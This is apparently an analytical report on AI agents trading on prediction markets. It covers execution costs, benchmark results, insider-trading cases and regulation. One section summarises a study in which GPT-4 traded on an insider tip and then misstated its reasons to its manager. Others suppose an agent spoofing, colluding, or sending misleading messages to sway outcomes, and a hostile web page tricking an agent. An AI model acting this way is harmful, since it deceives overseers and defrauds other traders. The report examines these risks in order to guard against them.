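The agent also has to look up the fee for each market. Kalshi's *Fees* explains that some markets have their own rates and that only some charge makers, but River Markets lists the 1.75% maker rate for every category. The rules also change. *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026) reported a new maker charge on Kalshi's parlays in August. Polymarket adds its fee when it matches the order, so the price in the order doesn't include it.

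### Order types and partial fills

A market order accepts whatever prices are available, while a limit order sets the worst price the agent will accept. The agent can also specify what should happen to any part of the order that doesn't fill at once. For 2,000 contracts, the main choices work out as follows:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Market order | Buys 2,000 at an average of $0.6475 |
| Limit of $0.65, immediate-or-cancel | Buys 1,500 and cancels the rest |
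| Limit of $0.65, good-till-cancelled | Buys 1,500 and leaves a bid for 500 at $0.65 |
| Limit of $0.65, fill-or-kill | Buys nothing, because only 1,500 are available |

For most agents, an immediate-or-cancel limit order is the safest default. It caps the price and cancels any unfilled portion so that it can't fill later. Fill-or-kill prevents a partial purchase, but it doesn't cap the price unless the agent also sets a limit. Wang and colleagues' Raven-Agent uses fill-or-kill market orders, but first reduces the stake to fit the available liquidity.

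After a partial fill, the agent has to check what it owns. If it asked for 2,000 contracts, received 1,500 and treats the order as failed, it may send the whole order again and end up with far more than it intended.

Partial fills are more dangerous when a trade has two parts. Suppose YES costs $0.55 and NO costs $0.43, so buying both guarantees a two-cent profit before fees. If only the YES order fills, the agent is left with a bet that the event will happen. *ALPHAOPSBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for trading programs written by language models, points out that making each order fill-or-kill doesn't solve this, because one order can still fill while the other fails.

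Prices can also change between the forecast and the order. If the agent reads the order book, researches for ten minutes and then sends a market order, it pays the new price. A limit order protects it if the price has risen. But if bad news has pushed the price down, the order can still fill, and the contract may look cheap only because the forecast is out of date. The same problem arises while a human decides whether to approve the trade.

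Even a live data feed can lag. For *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), Dubach recorded Polymarket's public order-book feed for 52 days. In a typical market, half the updates reached his archive within 42 milliseconds, but one in a hundred took more than six seconds. Those delays came from his recording system and don't measure Polymarket's speed. An agent's connection could lag in the same way, so the agent should check the timestamp on each update.

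### Why standing orders fill at the wrong time

A standing order appears to save money. A bid of $0.58 on Kalshi costs about $0.584 with the maker fee, while taking the offer at $0.60 costs $0.617 with the taker fee. If the contract is worth $0.66, the bid appears to have an edge of 7.6 cents, compared with 4.3 cents for taking the offer.

However, other traders decide when the bid fills. Suppose over the next hour there is a 25% chance of good news that raises the true probability to 0.78, a 25% chance of bad news that lowers it to 0.54, and a 50% chance of no news. Nobody sells at $0.58 after good news, somebody sells to the bid immediately after bad news, and there is a 30% chance that somebody sells to it if there is no news.

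The bid then fills 40% of the time, and in most of those cases the news was bad. The contracts it buys are worth an average of (0.25 × $0.54 + 0.15 × $0.66)/0.40, or $0.585. The expected profit falls from 7.6 cents to less than a tenth of a cent. Traders call this adverse selection, and whirligigbear's *Maker/Taker Math on Kalshi* treats it as the cost to weigh against the lower maker fee.

The size of the effect depends on how quickly the agent reacts to news. If the agent runs only every five minutes, faster traders can sell to it at its old bid prices before it runs again. Kalshi doesn't charge for cancelling, so the agent can give its bids a short expiry, cancel them before scheduled announcements and post them again afterwards.

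### The cost of getting out

To sell, the agent needs bids, which may be even thinner than the offers. Suppose it has bought 800 contracts for $490 and the book contains bids for 200 at $0.57, 400 at $0.54 and 900 at $0.50. Selling immediately brings in $430, which is $60 less than the agent paid. With another $27 in Kalshi fees, it loses $87, about three and a half times the $24.71 it expected to make.

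An agent that holds the contracts until the market settles avoids this cost. It still needs to know the exit price, because it may have reason to sell if its forecast changes, the rules are disputed or it reaches a loss limit. Valuing all 800 contracts at the best bid of $0.57 gives $456, $26 more than the agent could get by selling them.

The bids may also disappear. Dubach found that in the median market, the traders who post standing orders were as concentrated as 32 traders of equal size would be. In the most concentrated tenth of markets, the equivalent number was about eight or fewer. If a few such traders withdraw after surprising news, an agent may have almost no one to sell to.

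### How common thin markets are

Most trading takes place in a small share of markets. Sports made up about 87% of Kalshi's $39.7 billion in trading in the year to February 2026, according to River Markets. On Polymarket, *ALPHAOPSBENCH* counted 1.28 million yes-or-no markets and 183.6 million trades between June and September 2026, an average of 144 trades per market. The typical market probably had far fewer, because popular markets account for so much of the trading.

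Dubach examined spreads and depth in more detail across 600 Polymarket markets in February and March 2026: the 100 with the highest volume and 500 chosen at random from those with at least 100 trades.

| Average price | Markets | Median spread, as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Below $0.10 | 33 | 18.2% |
| $0.10 to $0.20 | 18 | 13.4% |
| $0.50 to $0.60 | 214 | 4.0% |
| $0.60 to $0.70 | 27 | 4.4% |
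| $0.80 to $0.90 | 15 | 2.2% |

The running example's three-cent spread is 5.1% of its midpoint, slightly wider than the median for its price range. Even a one-cent spread is expensive on very cheap contracts, since it is 18% of the price at 5.5 cents.

In the median market, only 13.6% of the quantity in the first ten price levels was at the best price. The running example is similar, with 15% of its offers at $0.60. The best price is therefore a poor guide to what a large order will cost, even in a fairly ordinary market.

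Depth rises more slowly than trading volume. In Dubach's statistical model, a market with ten times the volume has about 2.6 times the depth, other things being equal. Markets that have been open longer are also deeper, while the time left until closing makes no clear difference once the model accounts for age, price and volume. The agent therefore can't infer depth from volume alone. Some volume also isn't genuine. Trades that looked like traders trading with themselves made up about 1% of trades in the median market and 22% in the worst case.

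These figures probably understate how thin a randomly chosen market is, because Dubach excluded markets with fewer than 100 trades. Crypto contracts make up 58% of his sample, so the medians may not describe markets on politics or economics well.

### What execution costs do in tests

Some tests leave out execution. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days from August to October 2025, using live prices from ten popular Polymarket markets. The agents chose how to divide their money, and the simulation assumed that their trades didn't move prices. Only four models made money on Polymarket, and the median return was −22.4%. The simulation didn't charge for execution, so these losses came from the agents' decisions, and real spreads and fees would have made them larger.

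*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) gave seven models news and market data from Polymarket in February 2026, covering 5,097 markets that later settled. It simulated each purchase against the offers recorded in the order book, starting with the cheapest. With a maximum of $10 per trade, only two models made money: MiMo-V2-Flash returned 17.6% and Gemini-3-Flash 6.2%. The other five lost between 9.2% and 25.2%.

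Returns held up at sizes up to about $100 per trade, then shrank as the size approached $1,000. Gemini's profit fell first, while MiMo's held up better until about $500. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market depth limits how much a forecasting advantage can earn. They are right about that limit, but the two models' initial profits are doubtful because their average returns were only 0.01 to 0.02 times the standard deviation of a single trade's return. Even with about 5,000 trades each, luck could explain returns that small.

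*PolyBench* also kept buying at higher prices until it had spent the budget. An agent with a maximum price would have bought less and avoided some of the worst fills. The decline at $1,000 therefore comes from both the lack of a price limit and the thin market. The recorded books contained only the five best price levels, so the test can't show what happens to larger orders.

*PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani's replay of four Kalshi events, lets agents post standing orders, which queue behind earlier ones. The language model that lost $110.62 there had 84% of its orders filled. It traded 2,077 contracts, and Kalshi charges at most 1.75 cents per contract, so its fees can't have exceeded about $36. Most of the loss must have come from poor trades and the spread.

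In the same test, a simple rule that bought after unusual price falls and sold after unusual rises made $66.68, mostly using standing orders. But $64.10 of the profit came from one volatile Bitcoin event. Four events are too few to show that the strategy works, so the result doesn't refute the warning about adverse selection.

*ALPHAOPSBENCH* shows how much assumptions about filling orders can vary. It used Qwen3.8-27B to turn written trading ideas into programs, either in one step or by designing the strategy before coding it. It then ran the programs in two simulators, using $1,000 accounts and Polymarket data from June to September 2026. One simulator replayed order books with limited depth and delays. The other inferred from past trades how much an agent could buy.

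| | Order-book replay | Assumed liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| Orders filled | About 26% | 96% to 98% |
| Average return, one-step programs | −3.5% | +0.8% |
| Average return, two-step programs | −3.4% | +0.6% |
| Length of each test | Two hours | Up to 48 hours |

The two simulators ran different sets of programs over different periods, so the difference in returns does not measure how much realistic execution reduces them. But given the fill rates, a developer who assumes that nearly every order fills may be testing a strategy that could not have made most of its trades.

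A separate test kept the trades fixed to isolate the effect of fees. Under assumed liquidity, the average return fell from 0.63% without fees to 0.22% with a 1% fee and −0.20% with a 2% fee. In another of the benchmark's tests, on three selected markets, orders 16 times larger bought about five times as much in one market, three times as much in another, and no more in the third.

### Why simulated trading flatters an agent

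A recorded order book doesn't change in response to the agent's trades. If the agent buys all 800 contracts offered at $0.60 and $0.62, sellers in a real market may conclude that the buyer knows something and raise their prices. In a replay, the next recorded snapshot may show the same offers again, so the agent can buy contracts it has already bought.

Standing orders are even harder to simulate. The historical record shows which trades took place, but not whether the agent's order would have been ahead of someone else's or whether traders would have behaved differently after seeing it. A replay that fills the order too readily understates adverse selection, while one that makes the order wait too long can overstate adverse selection and miss trades that a real agent would have completed.

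The choice of markets can also make an agent's test results look better than its real trading would. *LiveTradeBench* used popular markets, and *ALPHAOPSBENCH* tested programs on active, liquid ones. The simulations are therefore more believable for those markets, but the results don't apply to an agent that trades wherever it finds the largest gap between its forecast and the price. Large gaps may be common in thin markets because few traders have tried to correct them.

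A small live test is the best way to check a simulation. The agent should record the price it expected, the price it paid and the share of each order that filled. If the simulation assumed one cent of slippage per contract and the real orders average three, the extra two cents eliminate an expected profit of two cents per contract.

### When many agents act on the same signal

On 13 October 2025, most of the agents in *LiveTradeBench* abruptly switched from NO to YES on a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire that year. They used different models but received news through the same system. The switch earned them no profit. Their trades were simulated, so each agent got the same price no matter how many others were buying.

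In a real market, the agents would have competed for the same offers. Suppose five agents each want 400 contracts from the order book at the start of this section, and each correctly estimates a probability of 0.66.

| Order of arrival | Average price | Expected profit before fees |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0.605 | $22 |
| Second | $0.620 | $16 |
| Third | $0.650 | $4 |
| Fourth | $0.6625 | −$1 |
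| Fifth | $0.700 | −$16 |

The fourth and fifth agents lose money on average even though their forecasts are correct. A maximum price of $0.65 would have protected them, because the fourth would have bought only 300 contracts and the fifth none.

Crowding can also mislead agents that arrive later. They see the price rise from $0.60 to $0.70 and may treat the rise as evidence of new information, when only other agents' buying caused it. If a correction to the news then makes all five agents sell, they compete to sell 2,000 contracts into the book described above, which has bids for only 1,500.

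Using a different model gives only partial protection, because models given the same news tend to make similar errors. Setting a maximum price matters more, and the agent should not raise that price just because the market has moved in the direction it predicted.

### Checks before the order

Code outside the model can run five checks just before it sends an order. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points for a small account, and the developer should adjust them using the agent's trading records. The last column applies the checks to a Kalshi order for 320 contracts that stays within the $200 limit per trade, including fees.

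| Check | Rule | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh price | The book is less than five seconds old, and the best offer has moved no more than two cents since the forecast | The offer is still $0.60 |
| Maximum price | The last contract leaves at least two cents of expected profit after the fee | $0.62 |
| Share of visible depth | The order takes no more than half the contracts available at or below the maximum price | 320 of 800, or 40% |
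| Expected profit after all costs | At least 5% of the money spent | $13.43 on $192.40, or 7% |
| Exit price | Selling at once would lose no more than 15% of the money spent, including fees | About $24, or 13% |

If the order fails the depth or exit check, the code can reduce the number of contracts and try again. If the price has moved too far, the agent should search for news again before it trades. The code should never respond to a failed check by raising the maximum price.

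Expected profit also depends on how long the money is tied up. Raven-Agent ranks trades with this formula:

monthly score = (probability/price − 1) × 30/days until settlement

At a price of $0.60 and a forecast of 0.66, the score is 10% if the market settles in 30 days and 1% if it settles in 300. The formula helps the agent compare trades with similar edges, but it also magnifies forecast errors in markets that are about to close. Lee and colleagues found that Claude's forecasts did worst relative to the market price at that stage. The agent should therefore use the score only to rank trades that have passed the other checks.

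## Trades that break the law or harm other people

A trade can be illegal even when the forecast is good, the market's rules are clear, the stake is modest and the price is fair. For example, the agent may have learned the outcome from its user's work email, or it may be able to help bring about the outcome it has bet on. Most public evidence on such trades is about people who chose the bets themselves. The evidence on AI agents comes mainly from simulations and from reasoning about what their tools allow them to do.

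### Confidential information

Suppose the contract in the running example is about whether a company will launch a product by the end of January, and the user works for that company. The agent can read the user's mailbox because it also manages the user's calendar. It reads in a message that the engineers have finished early, raises its forecast from 0.60 to 0.95, and places an order for YES that looks ordinary to the exchange.

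The main US rule against such trades is the CFTC's Rule 180.1, which bans fraud and manipulation in swaps, futures and commodity trades. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that trading on nonpublic information is generally unlawful under this rule only if the trader deceptively obtained or used the information in breach of a duty to its source. The law firm Willkie (2026) notes that the CFTC deliberately left derivatives markets more open to such trading than stock markets. For example, a farmer who knows that his own harvest is poor may trade wheat futures, but an employee probably may not secretly bet on the employer's launch plans.

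The best-known case of 2026 concerns Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army soldier. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, from about 8 December 2025 he helped plan the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. He opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and made about 13 YES bets, totalling about $33,034, on contracts such as "Maduro out" by 31 January. US forces captured Maduro on 3 January, and Van Dyke allegedly made a profit of $409,881. Prosecutors say he then moved most of the money through a foreign cryptocurrency vault and asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email.

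He faces three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act, one of wire fraud and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that this was the CFTC's first insider-trading case over event contracts. His lawyers argue that the bets were gambling and that the Act doesn't cover them. Fisher's *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (2026) reports that the judge seemed sceptical at a hearing in October and called the use of confidential information "the core criminality". She set the trial for 7 December.

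Van Dyke staked about 7.5 cents for every dollar he allegedly got back, so market prices implied that these outcomes were unlikely. An agent with the same information would have found a very large gap between its forecast and the price. Holding trades with large gaps for human review would catch such an order, but only if the reviewer asks where the information came from. The trade could also have harmed people who never used the market, because unusual buying before a secret raid can warn the other side.

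A second case involved Gabriel Perez, who operated the White House teleprompter and saw President Trump's speeches in advance. Between December 2025 and February 2026 he traded Kalshi contracts on which words the president would use, according to Renshaw, a Reuters reporter. In a settlement, he agreed to repay $107,539 in profits, pay a $65,000 penalty and stop trading for three years. The CFTC reduced the penalty because he cooperated, according to The Block's *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026).

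Office workers face the same risk. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a case much like that of an agent with access to work files, since auditors routinely see their clients' unpublished figures. Contracts on company earnings may also involve a second regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets. The SEC is watching prediction markets for insider trading and fraud, according to *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026).

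*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a simulation in which GPT-4 managed a stock portfolio for a struggling firm. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger and knew that management disapproved of insider trading. It bought the stock in about three quarters of the runs and usually gave its manager a different reason afterwards. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the rate doesn't carry over to current models, but the experiment shows why an agent's own explanation of a trade is weak evidence of what it relied on.

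Keeping the information away from the agent is a more reliable precaution. The trading agent should have its own account with no access to the user's mail, files or chat history, and software should log every document the agent opens. The user should also list their employer, its clients and any other organisation whose information they must keep confidential, so that code can block contracts about them. Removing access to a mailbox after the agent has read the information is not enough, because the information may remain in the agent's notes.

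### Manipulating prices and trading with oneself

In the thin order book described earlier, buying the 800 contracts offered at $0.60 and $0.62 raises the best offer to $0.65. Selling them immediately would lose money, but a manipulator could still profit if they have a larger bet elsewhere, or if other agents treat the higher price as new information and buy from them.

A trader who spoofs posts a large bid, intending to cancel it before anyone can sell to it, so that others think demand is strong. The Commodity Exchange Act bans this, but an agent that posts a bid it wants filled and withdraws it before a scheduled announcement is not spoofing. The difference is intent, which is hard to establish for software. An agent rewarded only for profit could learn that large, short-lived bids tend to precede good prices, even if its developer never mentioned spoofing.

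Agents may also learn to cooperate against other traders. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market with simple programs that learned from their profits. Without any agreement or communication, the programs learned to trade less aggressively against each other and earned more than they would have under competition. These were not language models, and the market was artificial, but the result still matters for enforcement because the law on collusion usually depends on finding an agreement.

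Wash trading means buying from oneself to create a false impression of activity. A February 2026 CFTC advisory, reproduced by Mondo Visione, lists wash sales and pre-arranged trades among the illegal practices in event contracts. Dubach found signs of wash trading on Polymarket.

A user's agents could trade with each other by accident. Suppose a user runs two agents in separate accounts, and one wants to buy 100 YES contracts at $0.60 while the other wants to sell them at that price. If the orders match, the user's total position does not change, but the user may pay Kalshi up to $2.10 in fees. An accidental match is probably not legally a wash sale, because a wash sale generally requires intent, but repeated matches will look suspicious. Kalshi's interface includes a setting that stops an account from trading with itself, but a user with several accounts needs a shared list of open orders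 that code checks before each new order.

### Influencing the event or the reports about it

Some traders can influence the events they bet on. According to Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union*, the CFTC found that Santos, a former congressman, had repeatedly traded a contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, and treated this as manipulation. The distinction from insider trading is useful for agents. A person who trades on his own plans may not have taken information from anyone, but he can still break the law if he then uses his influence over the outcome.

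People have also targeted the sources used to settle contracts. Polymarket settled some contracts using a map of the fighting in Ukraine made by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. In November 2025, the institute said that somebody had made an unauthorised edit to the map, which showed a Russian advance in a town on which traders had bet. In March 2026, The Times of Israel reported that gamblers had threatened its correspondent Emanuel Fabian to make him change an article about an Iranian missile strike.

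An AI agent might have an incentive to do something similar. Suppose it holds the 320 YES contracts from the earlier order. Any action that raises the chance of a YES payout by ten percentage points adds $32 to their expected value. If the agent can send email, post on social media or edit public pages, it could press a company to announce early, spread a misleading claim or ask a journalist for an unwarranted correction. It could also submit one-sided evidence when traders dispute a resolution. A human might not consider $32 worth the effort, but an agent can send a thousand messages at almost no cost.

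This risk is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. An agent told only to maximise profit has a reason to use such tools, but current models are also trained to refuse deception. Refusals are unreliable when the harmful step looks harmless, such as a polite request to update a web page. The simplest protection is to give the trading agent only read-only tools and one tool that places orders. If the user also wants to automate posting or sending email, a separate agent without access to the positions should do that work. The user must also prevent the trading agent from passing instructions to that agent.

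### What the exchanges forbid

Exchange rules often go further than the law. Akin notes that some prediction markets ban anyone who can influence an event from trading on it, even if they never use that influence. Lowenstein, another law firm, describes two congressional candidates who each bought less than $100 of Kalshi contracts on their own races. Kalshi suspended both for five years and imposed penalties of $539.85 and $784.

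An agent could easily make the same trade. It scans thousands of markets, and it may find unusually good information about a contract on the user's own election, company or football team. The user would then face a penalty several times the stake for a purchase they never saw. A block list has to cover events the user can influence as well as events they have confidential information about.

Both exchanges generally allow automation, so whether a trade is allowed usually depends on what the agent does and on whose behalf. Polymarket's published agent toolkit includes an unusual restriction. According to its notice, the ban on trading from the United States and certain other places also applies to the programming interface and to agents developed by people in those places. Read literally, this could exclude an agent that an American built for a user in a permitted country.

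An exchange may check the internet address an order comes from, but an agent often runs on a rented server. If that server is abroad, the agent can reach a site that its user is not allowed to use. The software should therefore check where the user is and refuse the order if the location is unclear.

### The dispute over state gambling law

In the United States, who may trade can also depend on the state. Many state gaming authorities want to regulate sports contracts as gambling, and the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* describes the lawsuits that followed. The CFTC has sided with the exchanges, challenging several states' orders and prosecutions and intervening in cases in Ohio, Massachusetts and Nevada, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations*. Law360's *CFTC Proposes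 Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that in October 2026 the agency proposed rules to codify its view that event contracts fall under its "exclusive jurisdiction".

The dispute is largely about whether an event contract is a "swap", which by statute includes contracts on events with a potential economic consequence. If a sports or political contract is not a swap, the CFTC has weaker authority over it, and state gambling law may apply, with its own licences and age limits. An agent that trades sports contracts legally in one state could then break the rules when its user moves to another. Sports contracts make up most of Kalshi's trading volume, so this would affect many users.

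The same question matters for insider trading, because much of the case against Van Dyke depends on the Commodity Exchange Act. Prosecutors argue that the Maduro contracts "are inherently economic" and count as swaps even under the test used by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). Even if prosecutors lost that argument, such trades would not be safe, because wire fraud is a separate charge and the exchanges' own bans would still apply.

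### New CFTC rules

A rule that the CFTC approved in November 2026 will make trades easier to trace. Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) explains that from 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities, and reporting on event contracts will move closer to the system for futures. The proposed version required each customer's name, address, occupation and employer. The CFTC called the information "necessary to detect insider trading and prevent wash trading", according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*.

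Data on traders' employers would help an exchange spot an auditor's agent buying contracts on the auditor's client. Investigators would also need the agent's log to find out whether a human or a model chose the trade, and which documents the model had read.

The CFTC also proposed new criteria in June 2026 for deciding which event contracts are contrary to the public interest. The proposal defines "gaming" and includes a test for when a contract "involves" an activity such as war or crime (Federal Register, 2026). The criteria govern which contracts exchanges may list, but do not set out what an AI agent may do once a contract is open for trading.

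### Who answers for an agent's trade

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court cannot fine it. The user is most likely to be held liable, because the account and the money are the user's and exchange terms generally make customers responsible for activity in their accounts. The Commodity Exchange Act also attributes an agent's acts to the person the agent acts for. But Congress wrote this rule with human agents and employees in mind, and it is unsettled how it applies to software that chose an illegal trade by itself.

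Liability under Rule 180.1 depends largely on the user's state of mind, because the rule covers intentional and reckless conduct. A user who tells an agent to search the company's files for profitable bets has a poor defence, while someone who connected a mailbox for scheduling and didn't know that the trading software could read it has a better one. A user who knew about the access but never thought about the risk falls between the two. Whether that is reckless will probably depend on how obvious the danger was, and warnings from the developer would make it more obvious.

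Developers can be held liable for wilfully helping a customer break the law, but this is hard to prove. Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer, built custom software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. US prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding the scheme. In 2019 the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other counts, and prosecutors dropped them. The CFTC later settled a civil case against his company. A developer who sells a general agent that happens to learn spoofing is further removed from the offence than Thakkar, who built specific functions for one customer.

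A developer may also need to register with the CFTC as a commodity trading advisor. An exemption covers many sellers of general advice, but not those who direct customers' accounts or tailor advice to individual customers. A developer whose agent picks trades for thousands of users looks much more like the second group, although the developer could argue that users direct their own accounts by running the software.

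CFTC Rule 166.2 requires a broker to have either the customer's specific authorisation before a trade, including the exact contract and amount, or written authorisation to trade without it. These options are much like per-trade approval and standing approval. The rule clearly matters when a broker supplies the agent, but it is less clear what a broker must check when a customer connects an outside agent that sends orders in the customer's name.

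Exchanges must monitor trading and enforce their rules, but that doesn't make them liable for every bad trade. In a December 2024 advisory, CFTC staff reminded regulated firms that their existing obligations apply whether or not they use AI. The advisory doesn't settle how to divide blame when, for instance, a hostile web page tricks a developer's agent into making a prohibited trade in a user's account.

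### Knight Capital

Runaway trading software has been a problem in stock markets for longer than in prediction markets. The standard example is Knight Capital, a large US broker that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's order of October 2013 describes what happened.

Knight had updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, and the update reused a setting that had once switched it on. An earlier change had disconnected Power Peg from the count of shares already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

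Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, at a rate of roughly 1,500 trades a second. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

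Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that accumulated the unwanted positions, but the limit wasn't connected to the program that sent the orders, so it didn't stop any of them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

An agent that resends a partly filled order because it thinks the first attempt failed makes the same mistake on a smaller scale. Human approval would have helped at Knight only at the right point in the process. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the 212 customer orders, because the error came afterwards, and nobody could have reviewed the four million trades one at a time. A working account limit, checked before each order went out, would have stopped the losses early.

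### What rules for automated trading require

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the 2010 market access rule, applies to brokers that send orders to US stock exchanges. These brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear wrong because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks directly, so a customer's trading program can't switch them off.

The European Union's more detailed rules for algorithmic trading cover firms whose software decides parameters of an order, such as its price or timing, with little or no human involvement. These firms must have limits on price, order value, volume and the number of messages sent, and a kill function that can cancel all unfilled orders at once. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must stop until a designated employee restarts it. A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked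 only in exceptional circumstances, and a human must authorise each such order.

These rules do not automatically cover a private user's agent on Kalshi or Polymarket. The SEC's rule applies to securities brokers and the EU's applies to financial instruments, while several European countries treat prediction markets as gambling. The closest US equivalent for Kalshi is a set of CFTC principles from 2020, which require futures exchanges to apply risk controls to electronic orders before executing them. The CFTC had earlier proposed more specific duties for automated traders, known as Regulation AT, but withdrew the proposal in 2020.

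FINRA, the body that supervises US securities brokers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or misuse sensitive data. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. This guidance does not require a human to approve every order. Brokers in event contracts mainly answer to the CFTC and the National Futures Association rather than FINRA.

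| Rule or guidance | Controls in code | Human decision on each order |
|---|---|---|
| SEC market access rule | Required | Not required |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Required, with a kill function | Only to release a blocked order |
| CFTC principles for exchanges | Required at the exchange | Not required |
| CFTC Rule 166.2, for brokers | Not its subject | The default, unless the customer gives written authority |
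| FINRA's 2026 report | Suggested | Suggested as one option |

FINRA also has an older rule, Rule 3260, for accounts in which a broker's employee chooses the trades. The customer must consent in writing beforehand, and a designated person at the firm must promptly approve each order after the employee enters it. That person can catch a pattern of bad trades, but too late to stop the first one.

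## What happened when AI agents traded real money without approval

Few of these rules stop a private user from letting an agent trade alone. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most detailed public test of agents trading this way. Six language models each started with $10,000 in real money and traded on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. People monitored the system, but nobody could override a trade. All six accounts lost money.

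### Six accounts on Kalshi

Each model made a decision every 15 to 45 minutes. It received prices and resolution rules for contracts from a fixed list of 29 series, on subjects such as the daily high temperature in New York, inflation and the Oscars. It also received its positions, its recent results and a summary of patterns in its wins and losses. It could search the web, keep notes and trade. Its instructions were to maximise profit, check which side of a contract would win, and trade only when it expected a profit after fees. Code outside the model blocked any purchase that would put more than 15% of the account into one market.

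| Model | Trades | Return to 14 Feb | Return from then to 9 Mar | Total return | Settled positions that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | 28.8% |
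| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues published the returns up to 14 February and for the whole period, so the returns for the later weeks can be calculated. The accounts lost $14,369 in total.

### How the models lost the money

The largest source of losses was repeated misjudgement of the weather. Grok 4.1 Fast won only 15.8% of its settled weather positions, and Gemini 3 Pro won 27.9%. Gemini's account peaked at $9,980.83 within a day of starting, then declined steadily until mid-February. Grok 4.1 Fast made few trades, but this did not protect it because its bets were larger. It lost about $24 per trade, while the other five models lost between $3 and $5.

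GLM-4.7 finished first despite winning less than a third of its settled positions, so the win rates need careful interpretation. The right baseline for a win rate is the price the model paid, not the "random 50% baseline" that Zhang and colleagues use for one model.

The models sold between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they tended to sell winners too early and hold losers to the end. GLM-4.7 fits this description. Its best settled position made $18.24, and its worst loss was $367.80. Across the six models, however, only 19% to 32% of early sales made a profit, so most of the positions they sold early were already losing. The system had no standing orders, so the models paid the spread on every early sale.

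Some models also made large bets on subjects they didn't know well. Grok 4.20 lost $927.64 on a single position unrelated to weather. GLM-4.7 lost all seven of its settled positions on financial markets, for a total of $420.90.

Grok 4.20 also had the worst loss in a single afternoon. Its account had reached $11,554.85 on 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions on weather and financial markets. On 11 February, the account fell 9% in just over five hours, from $10,195.81 to $9,278.80, when several related positions settled at a loss at the same time. The 15% cap could not prevent this because it applied to each market separately.

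This test gives little evidence about whether models disobey risk guidance in a prompt, although Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that they frequently do. Zhang and colleagues describe the guidance and the coded limits, but they did not measure how often the models followed the guidance. The large bets are consistent with models ignoring it. But much of the guidance was to trade only when the expected profit was positive, and a model that overestimates its chances can follow that advice on every trade and still lose.

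### How much the test proves

Weather contracts made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. The models had a basic web search and no dedicated weather data, while some of the traders on the other side probably used professional forecasts. The results therefore mostly show how well the models forecast short-term temperatures with poor tools, and we can't infer from them how the same models would have done on elections or interest rates. The six accounts also aren't independent tests, because the models traded the same contracts in the same two months.

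The models' ranking is also unreliable. The two accounts that had lost the most by 14 February lost the least afterwards, and the two that lost the most afterwards had been among the three best until then. Before the test, Grok 4.20 made 10.9% in a 23-day run of 112 trades on Kalshi. It then lost 20% in 57 days, so a profitable month is weak evidence that the next two will be profitable.

Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the amount of research and the result. Claude Opus 4.5 used the most text per decision and finished fourth, while Grok 4.20 used the least and finished second. This is a reason not to treat a long research log as a sign of quality. But with six accounts, a correlation would have to be above about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit. At least one published figure is also wrong. GPT-5.2's largest fall from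 a peak is listed as 18.4%, which is impossible for an account that ended 20.5% below its starting balance.

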